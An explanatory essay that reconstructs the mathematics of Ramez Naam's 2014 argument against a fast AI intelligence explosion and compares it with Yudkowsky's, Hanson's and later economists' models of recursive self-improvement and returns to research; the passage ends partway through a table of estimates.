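# Ramez Naam's "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye" and the mathematics of recursive self-improvement

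## What did Naam argue, and how does the model work?

"Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye" is a February 2014 blog post by Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist and former Microsoft computer scientist. It is about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Naam argued that this loop would not quickly produce vastly intelligent AI, because each improvement is harder to make than the last. He based his argument on a small growth model that one of his readers, Paul Baumbart, had charted.

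Naam was arguing against an idea that dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage.

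Good's passage gives no timetable for the explosion itself, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he expected such minds to create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale". The old rules might then stop applying "in the blink of an eye", the phrase that Naam's title echoes. Vinge also described one way the explosion could fail to happen. Hardware progress might level off because people could not automate the design work behind it. Naam's argument is similar, except that the AI does the design work and progress still levels off.

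A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that lasts minutes to weeks, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff is also called "foom", a term central to a long debate in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A generation is one cycle of self-improvement, in which an AI system produces its successor.

### The companion post and its chemistry example

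Naam had spent thirteen years at Microsoft, where he worked on early versions of Outlook, Internet Explorer and the Bing search engine. According to NEXT Conference's *Ramez Naam*, he also founded Apex NanoTechnologies, which made software for designing molecules. That may explain his main example. In early 2014 he wrote guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" made the general case, and the "Blink of an Eye" post followed with the mathematics. Both were out by 15 February, when a blogger wrote approvingly about them in SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014). *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) offered a friendly rebuttal the same month.

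*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the updated version of the first post that Naam put on his own site, begins with the claim that most real problems do not scale linearly, so doubling the effort does not double the result. His example is computational chemistry, the simulation of molecules on computers, which started in the 1950s. Computing power per dollar has risen by a factor of trillions since then, and the work is still hard. To model a molecule exactly, a chemist has to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The computation required grows so steeply that nobody tries this for more than a few electrons, and chemists use approximations instead. The fastest of these, which Naam also calls the least accurate, take work proportional to N², where N is the size of the system, so doubling the size of the molecule quadruples the work.

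How much this matters depends on the kind of non-linear scaling. If computing power rises a trillionfold, a method whose computation grows with the square of the system's size can handle a system a million times larger. If the computation instead doubles with every added particle, the method can handle only about 40 more particles.

Naam applied the example to AI by analogy. If designing intelligence is an N² problem, he wrote, then an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19% improvement, the next one less, and the series would level off at an overall doubling. (The post originally described the successor as "only 70% as intelligent", an arithmetical error.) The argument depends heavily on the analogy, but N measures the size of a physical system in chemistry and stands for a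 level of intelligence in AI, and nothing about molecules determines how hard it is to make a mind smarter. Naam did not measure that difficulty in the first post, and in the follow-up he left open whether it rises with the square of intelligence, with the cube, or exponentially.

Naam's second line of evidence was that corporations are already superhuman intelligences that work on improving themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and, Naam guessed, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Naam added that the first smarter-than-human AI might get good job offers, but would be no match for all the people and computers that had produced it, counting everyone who contributed to the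 chips and the metallurgy.

### What Naam granted

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate on the website io9, Naam told the futurist George Dvorsky that he "100% believe[d]" smarter-than-human machine intelligence to be possible in principle. He was just as clear in the first post, where he reasoned that minds are what brains do, brains are matter, and other matter could do the same.

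Naam's argument was partly about when advanced AI might arrive. Nobody knew how to build a sentient machine, he argued, and few people would pay for one, since a self-driving car with its own opinions is a worse product than one without them. A sentient machine would also raise ethical questions that investors would rather avoid, such as whether its owner may switch it off. The other route was to copy a human brain into a computer, but the only scanning methods with fine enough detail destroy the brain. These points are mostly about sentience, and the growth model does not depend on them. Dvorsky objected that human-like reasoning and sentience were beside the point, because powerful specialised systems could transform or endanger the world without either. He was right about the growth model, because the self-improvement loop requires only skill at building AI.

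They also disagreed about speed, though less than it first seems. Naam objected that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a value goes to infinity, as in division by zero, and that being twice as smart as a human does not let a mind make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only that AI would reach a very high level fairly quickly, and he said he was "still on the fence" about that. Naam replied that nature generally makes fast takeoffs difficult. He cited NP-hard problems, where, with every known method, computing time rises steeply as the problem grows, so that exponentially more computing power yields "something like linear progress". He also cited drug development, where progress had been slowing exponentially, a pattern jokingly called Eroom's Law (Moore's Law backwards).

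Naam also thought the technology could cause harm. He told Dvorsky that he expected an arms race in autonomous drones and that people already had to worry about software running out of control.

### The rules of the chart

The "Blink of an Eye" post plots the argument as curves. Gwern's critical essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which quotes the post at length, reproduces the chart's caption. Under the caption's conditions, intelligence means "ability to do A.I. R&D" (research and development), a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, and each curve's label gives the difficulty of developing intelligence. Under "x²", 2 units of intelligence are four times as hard to develop as 1 unit, because 2²/1² = 4.

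The model's outcome depends on the power in that label, which we can call the difficulty exponent, n. Making a mind of intelligence *I* takes work proportional to *I* to the power n. A mind ten times as intelligent takes ten times the work if n = 1, a hundred times if n = 2, and a thousand times if n = 3.

Calculating a curve from these conditions also requires a rule for how much work a mind of a given intelligence can do in one generation, which the caption does not specify. The simplest reading is that work is proportional to intelligence, so a mind of intelligence 2 does twice as much as a mind of intelligence 1. The numbers that follow are reconstructed using that reading.

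Take n = 2, and let one unit of work be the amount needed to make a mind of intelligence 1. A mind of intelligence 2 then costs 4 units. The original team has intelligence 1 and can make a mind of 2, so it must be able to do 4 units of work in a generation. Its creation, with twice the intelligence, does 8 units. The best mind it can make is therefore one whose intelligence squared is 8, which is 2.83. That mind does about 11.3 units and makes a successor of 3.36. For any n, the same reasoning gives

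next intelligence = 2 × (current intelligence)^(1/n)

Exponential difficulty needs its own version. If the work grows as e to the power *I*, so that each added unit of intelligence multiplies the work by about 2.72, the rule becomes

next intelligence = 2 + ln(current intelligence)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from a team of intelligence 1, the two rules produce these sequences:

| Difficulty | Team | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Ceiling |
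|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | none |
| n = 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.31 | 6.08 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 4 |
| n = 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 3.15 |

Every row starts with the same doubling, because the caption stipulates it. The rows part company only at the second generation.

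### Why the curves flatten

Measured in doublings of intelligence, the first generation adds one, the second adds 1/n, the third adds 1/n², and so on. For any n above 1, the total approaches n/(n − 1) doublings. With n = 2, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches two doublings, so intelligence that starts at 1 approaches 4. With n = 3, the total approaches one and a half doublings, and intelligence approaches about 2.83. When n is exactly 1, the terms do not shrink, and intelligence keeps doubling forever.

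The terms grow when n is below 1. With n = ½, a mind twice as intelligent takes only about 1.4 times the work, and the sequence runs 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768.

So n = 1 is the dividing line, and Naam's conclusion follows from it. In the follow-up he reported that every other model in Baumbart's spreadsheet converged, and that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway. In the updated first post he wrote, a little more carefully, that there is no takeoff unless difficulty scales "linearly or very close to linearly". The words "very close" matter because the ceiling can be enormous when n is only slightly above 1. At n = 1.1 it is eleven doublings, or 2,048 times the ability of the original team. At n = 1.01 it is 101 doublings, a number with 31 digits. Both curves flatten, so both converge, but an AI with two thousand times the research ability of its makers is roughly what Dvorsky meant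 by a very high level. The model gives a low ceiling only if n is well above 1.

The ceiling also depends on the rule's assumption that each designer starts from scratch and has only one generation's worth of work. At n = 2, a mind of intelligence 4 can do 16 units of work, exactly the amount required to design another mind of intelligence 4, so it only reproduces its own level. A mind of intelligence 16 can do 64 units of work, which produces a successor of intelligence 8. A real AI would at least be able to copy itself, but this rule doesn't allow it to do that or to build on its predecessor's designs.

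The rule also gives the size of each step but not how long it takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this duration, the "generation time", as a separate and neglected quantity. If every generation takes equally long, even the n = 1 row gives only steady exponential growth, without the shrinking intervals that Vinge had in mind. Intel's example supports Naam only in part. Doublings at a constant pace are good evidence against a takeoff in the blink of an eye, at least for a loop with people in it, but they look like the n = 1 row, which does not flatten. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns similarly objected that Intel's collective intelligence was growing exponentially. The parallel between Intel and the model is loose, because chip performance is not the same as skill at designing chips, and a company can also hire more engineers.

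### How closely the reconstruction fits

The figures in Naam's updated first post support the n = 2 row. He gives gains of 40% and 19% and an "overall doubling". In that row, the value rises 41% from 2 to 2.83, then 19% from 2.83 to 3.36, and doubles from 2 to its ceiling of 4.

The exponential row is less certain. In the passage Gwern quotes, Naam describes exponential difficulty as the bottom line of the chart, but in the table it levels off at 3.15, above the n = 3 row. This is because the cube rises faster over the short range that matters here. Going from 2 to 3 multiplies the work by 3.4 under the cubic rule and by 2.7 under the exponential one. Exponential growth overtakes the cube only at higher levels, which none of these minds reach. In this reconstruction, the exponential curve would be the lowest only if the chart included no power above about 2.5. Otherwise, Baumbart must have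 used a somewhat different rule for it.

Naam's sentence about that curve, as quoted, reads that if intelligence is exponentially difficult, "the super-intelligence does ascend". A "not" is almost certainly missing, because he had just said that every model but one converges, and the passage's point is that exponential difficulty is the worst case for the AI.

Naam stated that his curves leave out the hardware gains that come with time from Moore's Law, for as long as it continues, but include hardware that the AI designs for itself and any acceleration of Moore's Law that it causes. In the formula, intelligence already covers the AI's work on chips, which is part of its ability to do AI research and development. If the model also included the gains that come with time, a mind of the same intelligence could do more work in each generation than in the last, and the 2 at the front of the formula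 would no longer stay fixed.

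## Does the conclusion survive changes to the model?

The growth model has few enough parts that we can change one assumption at a time and see how each change affects the flat curves. One of Naam's figures needs correcting first.

### The 70% error

Naam's first post originally described the successor as "70% as intelligent" as its designer, but the figure should have been 141%. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers does twice the work, and under the square law twice the work yields √2 (about 1.41) times the intelligence. Naam had divided by √2 instead of multiplying. His figure would make the AI a worse designer than the people who built it, because a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, which would then build one of only 1.41 despite having twice the team's ability.

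Readers noticed the error, and one reported that Naam had addressed it in the comments under the post. Naam's updated version has the right figure. The correction matters because at 70% self-improvement fails on the first attempt, while at 141% it works and then gradually slows. Gwern, quoting the uncorrected sentence, objected that an AI could always equal itself by making a copy, which would take few resources. That is a good objection to the 70% figure, but in the corrected sequence every successor is better than a copy.

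### The height of the ceiling

For any difficulty exponent n above 1, a single formula gives the level at which the reconstructed model stops:

ceiling = 2^(n/(n−1))

The power n/(n−1) is the total number of doublings. It is small only when n is well above 1, and a chart of converging curves cannot show that n is that large.

The height of the ceiling depends on the size of the first step as well as on how fast the later steps shrink. The first step in the chart is a stipulated doubling, which is the 2 in the formula. If the original team could instead make a mind ten times as capable as itself in one generation, the ceiling would be 100 at n = 2 and about 32 at n = 3.

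### Building on earlier designs

Under the original rule, each AI designs its successor from scratch. This fits the chemistry analogy fairly well, since a chemist who has simulated a small molecule still has most of the work to do on a larger one. But engineers build on existing code, data and published results, so the rule fits engineering badly.

Suppose instead that work accumulates. Reaching intelligence *I* takes a running total of *I* to the power n units of work, and each AI has to supply only the difference between its own total and its successor's. At n = 2, a mind of intelligence 2 took 4 units to build. It does 8 more, bringing the total to 12, so its successor has intelligence 3.46, the square root of 12. That successor adds another 13.9 units and produces a mind of intelligence 5.08, which is above the old ceiling of 4.

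The long-run pattern is easier to see if growth is continuous. Work then accumulates at a rate proportional to intelligence, while a small gain in intelligence costs an amount proportional to *I* to the power (n − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the speed of growth:

dI/dt ∝ I^(2−n)

The table compares the two versions after five generations, using the same starting conditions for both.

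| Difficulty | Starting afresh: gen. 5 | Starting afresh: ceiling | Building on earlier work: gen. 5 | Building on earlier work: long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 32 | none | 162 | exponential |
| n = 1.5 | 6.08 | 8 | 17.8 | square of time |
| n = 2 | 3.83 | 4 | 8.57 | straight line |
| n = 3 | 2.82 | 2.83 | 4.79 | square root of time |
| Exponential | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.65 | logarithm of time |

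None of the cumulative versions has a ceiling, including the one with exponential difficulty, although its growth becomes extremely slow. Below n = 1, intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* confirms these patterns in a table of growth rates, which also covers the case just above the dividing line. At n = 1.001, intelligence grows roughly as time to the thousandth power. That is slower than exponential growth in the very long run, but the difference wouldn't matter to people living through it.

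So convergence, the feature of the chart that Naam stressed, comes from the assumption that every designer starts from scratch. His weaker claim holds up better, because when n is above 1, each generation's percentage gain is still smaller than the one before. At n = 2, the gains after the first doubling are 73%, 47%, 34% and 26%, which is steady progress rather than a runaway.

### The analogy with hard computing problems

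Naam expected a high n because many real problems become drastically harder as they grow. Gwern's essay deals mainly with this analogy. A proof that a problem is exponentially hard usually concerns finding the exact best answer in the worst case, but in practice people seldom need an exact answer or meet the worst case. Naam mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Gwern points out that researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

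Protein folding is a better test because Naam listed it among the problems that remained hard despite decades of faster computers. In a blind trial in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It had learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics, so it avoided the exponential growth in computation that an exact simulation requires.

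This doesn't change the growth model, which takes n as an input. It removes one reason to think n is high, but doesn't show that n is low. Naam also partly answers this point in advance by noting that an approximate method may give a wrong answer, which he calls "an important caveat" for an AI trying to improve itself. An error in the design of a successor could carry over into everything that successor builds, whereas an error in a delivery route wastes some fuel.

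Some evidence for steep difficulty does not depend on worst cases. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. If that performance were a good measure of the ability to do AI research, this would be Naam's exponential case. It may not be, because the same gain can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

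Gwern also objects that small advantages can have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the chess program Komodo would have taken about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at his peak. Gwern calculates that it would therefore have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. This objection doesn't change any of the curves, but it does change how much an AI could achieve under a low ceiling. An AI that levels off at four times the research ability of its makers might still beat them at most things that matter. Chess is a favourable example, though, because the winner of a match takes everything, and much research doesn't work that way.

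### More hardware and more copies

Gwern's complaint that Naam assumes fixed resources applies directly to the growth model, though it is only partly fair. Naam's curves include better hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not the additional computers that the AI, or the company that owns it, could buy.

If the work done in a generation is proportional to intelligence multiplied by hardware, ten times the hardware raises the ceiling tenfold at n = 2, a hundredfold at n = 1.5 and about threefold at n = 3. A one-off purchase of hardware therefore raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If the hardware doubles every generation, however, the ceiling keeps rising, and in the long run intelligence doubles each generation at n = 2 and grows 41% each generation at n = 3. Gwern makes the same point, that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, but that this stops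 progress only if the supply of computation stays fixed. Software that runs ten times as fast has the same effect as ten times the hardware, and complexity theory ignores such constant factors by design.

Copying changes the model more radically. As Gwern notes, training a champion Go player takes many years and a large pool of children to choose from, whereas a Go program can run on another computer. A fixed number of copies works like a fixed amount of extra hardware. But suppose the number of copies rises in proportion to intelligence, because better AIs also find ways to run more cheaply. A mind of intelligence 2 then has twice the ability and twice the copies, so it does four times the work of the original team. At n = 2 that is exactly enough to make a mind of 4, which can make a mind of 8, and so on without limit. The dividing line moves from n = 1 to n = 2, even if every designer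 starts afresh.

That calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, which is doubtful. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but if two research teams come up with the same idea, the duplicate is mostly worthless. If it takes four times as many researchers to do twice as much research, the example above levels off at 16 instead of running away, which is still four times Naam's ceiling.

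The copies may also be unable to do some of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that Naam's single measure of intelligence combines. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more AI research, much as population growth adds human researchers. Greater capability lets AI take on research tasks that previously only people could do. With a fixed amount of computing power, neither is enough alone. More efficient AIs do more of the tasks they can already do, while people remain the bottleneck on the rest. More capable AIs must spread the same computing power over more tasks, so each gets less. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development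 of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

Even very able copies need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for training among the possible bottlenecks. A shortage of either would slow the loop if clever AI researchers cannot make up for it. Gwern's answer, that an AI can acquire more compute, is right in principle, but chips take time to make and the growth model does not represent time.

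### How long each generation takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord adds back the time each generation takes. He proves that a loop made of separate generations produces a finite-time singularity only if the gains in intelligence add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total.

After any finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount, intelligence is still finite. To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop must therefore complete infinitely many generations by then. If generations last 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they all finish within two years. If they last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If the lengths shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain per generation produces a singularity.

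Naam's original curves fail the first condition whenever n is above 1, so they could not reach infinity however short the generations became. The result also weakens the case against Naam. The cumulative equation has a singularity below n = 1 only because it treats every gain as feeding back instantly. If each generation takes a fixed time, intelligence grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better training process can take months. An AI can revise the software tools around it within seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the AI itself stays the same.

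Hertling had reached a similar view in 2014 by thinking about testing. He imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. Run one after another, the tests would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. He argued that the AI could not run many at once because each would need another 10,000 computers. He agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. However, the estimate depends on the size of the tests. If the AI could test its ideas on versions a hundredth of its size, 100 at a time, all 1,000 tests would take five days.

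Training time is the modern form of the same problem. Developers carry their methods over from one model to the next, but they often train the new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating once AI does all the research, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to make training faster. In a simple analysis, the pace of progress doubles after about six doublings of software efficiency, compared with five without retraining.

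A sudden start makes the delay longer. In Forethought's toy model, full automation arrives while a training run still takes 100 days, and retraining stretches the time to the model's singularity from about 5 months to about 16. If runs take 30 days at the start, retraining roughly doubles the time. The calculations are rough and leave out improvements that need no retraining, but a delay of that size is enough to rule out a singularity within minutes or weeks, though not nearly enough to rule out one within a couple of years.

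Ord thinks there is reason for concern even without a singularity. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and safety research and public institutions might not keep up.

Hertling's soft takeoff requires even less, because no later AI has to be better designed than the first. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers will need only about 100 ten years later, and one computer ten years after that. He expected this to produce a civilisation of such AIs, all thinking faster than humans.

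## How do Yudkowsky and later growth models treat the same question?

Naam based his view of how hard it is to improve intelligence mostly on chemistry and other hard computing problems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), published the year before Naam's post, drew on the history of brains, chess and science and reached the opposite conclusion. Economists have since expressed the question as an equation, and researchers have begun to estimate its main parameter.

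### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a gain in thinking ability produces. He explains it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

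Yudkowsky calls k below 1 an "intelligence fizzle", and the argument he gives for it closely resembles the one Naam made a few months later. In this argument, most search problems are exponentially large, so improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that starts with 1,000 units of work gets 6.908 units of improvement. If it reinvests those, it gets 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and people have some time to react. Yudkowsky himself thought k would be far above 1.

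The reactor also shows why k alone does not determine the speed of growth. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes rather than faster only because 0.6% of them came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory, so he expected short delays as well as high returns.

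In Naam's curves 1/n plays the part of k, since it is the ratio of each generation's gain in doublings to the one before.

### The evidence from evolution

Hominid evolution is Yudkowsky's main evidence against steeply diminishing returns. If every improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, natural selection should have needed longer and longer for each step. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. Brain size grew at a roughly constant or slightly increasing rate.

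Yudkowsky also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and more thinking were worth little, selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he infers that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, which would hide a rise in the difficulty of improving brains. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. At a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the gains from each mutation had shrunk that much, brain evolution would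 nearly have stopped.

Yudkowsky also considers whether the human advantage was a one-off. On this view, people reached the Moon because language let millions of them pool their knowledge, and no comparable gain remains. He accepts that hominids crossed such thresholds but doubts that a species this young has already crossed them all.

This is decent evidence that the difficulty did not explode up to human intelligence. It is much weaker as a measurement of that difficulty, because neither brain size nor reproductive success measures research ability. Even on Yudkowsky's reading, a straight line between accumulated selection and intelligence corresponds to n = 1, which gives exponential growth when work accumulates. His case for an explosion relies on the AI being a far better designer than natural selection and reinvesting its gains quickly. He also assumes that the difficulty curve has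 no sharp bend just above the human level, which fossils cannot confirm or rule out.

### Speed, numbers and inefficiency

Yudkowsky asks whether faster thinking would produce faster research. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. That speed is little use to researchers who are waiting for equipment, and he grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But most laboratories close at night, which would make no sense if instruments limited their research. He concludes that thinking is usually the bottleneck, though he expected better algorithms to matter more than raw speed.

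The evidence on numbers looks at first like support for Naam. The world has far more scientists than it used to, yet Yudkowsky saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. (He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, and said this weakened the example substantially.)

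If such cases arise because the problems are getting harder, or have to be solved one after another, a million AI researchers would run into the same trouble. They might avoid it if the cause is people and their institutions, since human scientists cannot copy a skill from one head to another, spend years in training, and often duplicate one another's work. Yudkowsky blames mainly the institutions, while admitting that the sociology of science is not his field. A large part of his case therefore depends on a judgement about why science has slowed, and the same slowdown is standard evidence for diminishing returns.

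He uses inefficiency again to argue that an AI would have less to beat than it seems. Seven billion brains perform very roughly 10^26 operations a second, but most people aren't scientists, and most scientists aren't working on AI. One well-funded project might therefore be able to afford as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to the problem. This challenges Naam's remark that the first smarter-than-human AI would be no match for all the people and computers behind it. The argument is about the size of the competition, however, so it doesn't show how fast returns diminish.

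### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's position in a February 2013 post, which they reprinted in the book of their debate. He accepted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought one more new factor was unlikely to cause another such speedup, unless there was a specific reason to think this one unusual.

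Hanson also thought that those three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that most innovation consists of many small improvements. Both points make it less likely that one project would race ahead of everybody else. He put the chance of a single AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, while Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson preferred evidence from the economic literature on growth, whose concepts many researchers had already tested on real cases. Yudkowsky objected that people can choose whichever historical comparison suits them, and that a model of the underlying causes is safer when the thing doing the research changes. Both have a point, but three events are a very small sample, and Yudkowsky's causal model had no measured numbers in it.

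Hanson agrees with Naam only in part. He doubted that one AI would take off alone, but he had predicted a world economy that doubles every month to every year. Hanson thinks growth can be very fast if the gains spread widely, whereas Naam thinks the gains themselves shrink.

### Naam and Yudkowsky on the same example

Naam and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions, but both make the outcome depend on a returns curve that neither measured. Naam inferred from hard computing problems that the curve flattens. Yudkowsky expected it to stay steep because evolution kept making progress despite being blind and wasteful, and because human minds seemed to him far from the best possible design.

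Naam and Yudkowsky both use the example of chip-making. Yudkowsky, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil in mind, had already answered arguments like Naam's that relied on Intel's steady doublings. He noted that the engineers' brains had stayed the same throughout. If the engineers ran on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and the speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He did not take those figures literally, but he thought that any smooth difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could make only slower-than-exponential progress.

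That last step holds only if the amount of research stays constant, but Intel's grew exponentially. With exponentially growing effort, chips can improve exponentially whatever the value of n. The useful comparison is between the growth rates of research effort and chip performance. Yudkowsky came close to making this comparison when he noted that computing power had doubled faster than Intel's investment. That suggests returns above 1 for chips, though chip performance is different from the ability to do AI research.

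AlphaFold 2 made protein folding a poor example for Naam, and it is an awkward one for Yudkowsky too. He thought that if thinking alone could predict the shapes of proteins, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". Six years after AlphaFold 2 it has not followed, although he was imagining a superintelligence that would go on to design the machinery.

### Jones's equation

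Yudkowsky asked for somebody to write the competing returns curves down formally. Growth economists already had a suitable equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology keeps improving, but more slowly than exponentially.

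AI changes this when it supplies the labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the step for a fixed stock of compute, C. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that the research labour available is L = C × A. The equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same condition through the returns to research, r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Above 1 progress accelerates, at 1 it continues at the same percentage rate, and below 1 it slows.

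Ord instead uses r for the whole power 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research are 1.5 but Ord's r is 1.2. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so the dividing line is the same.

Naam's difficulty exponent is the reciprocal of the returns to research:

n = 1/r

This translation is a reconstruction that neither Naam nor the economists give. If one doubling of effort yields r doublings of ability, then one doubling of ability takes 1/r doublings of effort. Effort is therefore proportional to ability raised to the power 1/r, which is Naam's rule with n = 1/r. His square law means r = 0.5, and his cubic law means r = 0.33. Saying that intelligence is "harder than linear" to improve means that r is below 1.

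The match is exact when work accumulates and researchers never duplicate one another, because the power in the equation becomes 2 − n when λ = 1. If λ is lower, the dividing line doesn't move, but growth moves away from it more slowly in either direction. The match also requires "intelligence" to mean the total research ability of all the AI copies running on the available chips. Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, and leaves out the option of making each AI cleverer.

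Even if r is below 1, progress could surge at first. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies employ thousands. If research labour suddenly grew a thousandfold, λ were 0.5 and Naam's square law held, progress would begin about 32 times as fast as before and return to its old pace only after efficiency had risen a thousandfold. If efficiency had previously been tripling every year, that rise would take about two years instead of a little over six. This calculation ignores every other bottleneck, but it shows that progress can be worryingly fast for a couple of years despite diminishing returns.

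### What are the returns to research?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs double every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5. Erdil and colleagues (2024) were among those who applied equations of this kind to AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen after full automation, and later estimates are modeled on their returns-to-software parameter. Davidson and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to hardware and found that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

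Newer estimates lie on both sides of the dividing line. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli estimated a central value of 1.07, with a wide interval, from published measurements of how fast AI methods become more efficient on a fixed set of tasks.

| Estimate | Central r | 95% interval for r | Equivalent n |
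|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | – | 0.53 to 0.83 |
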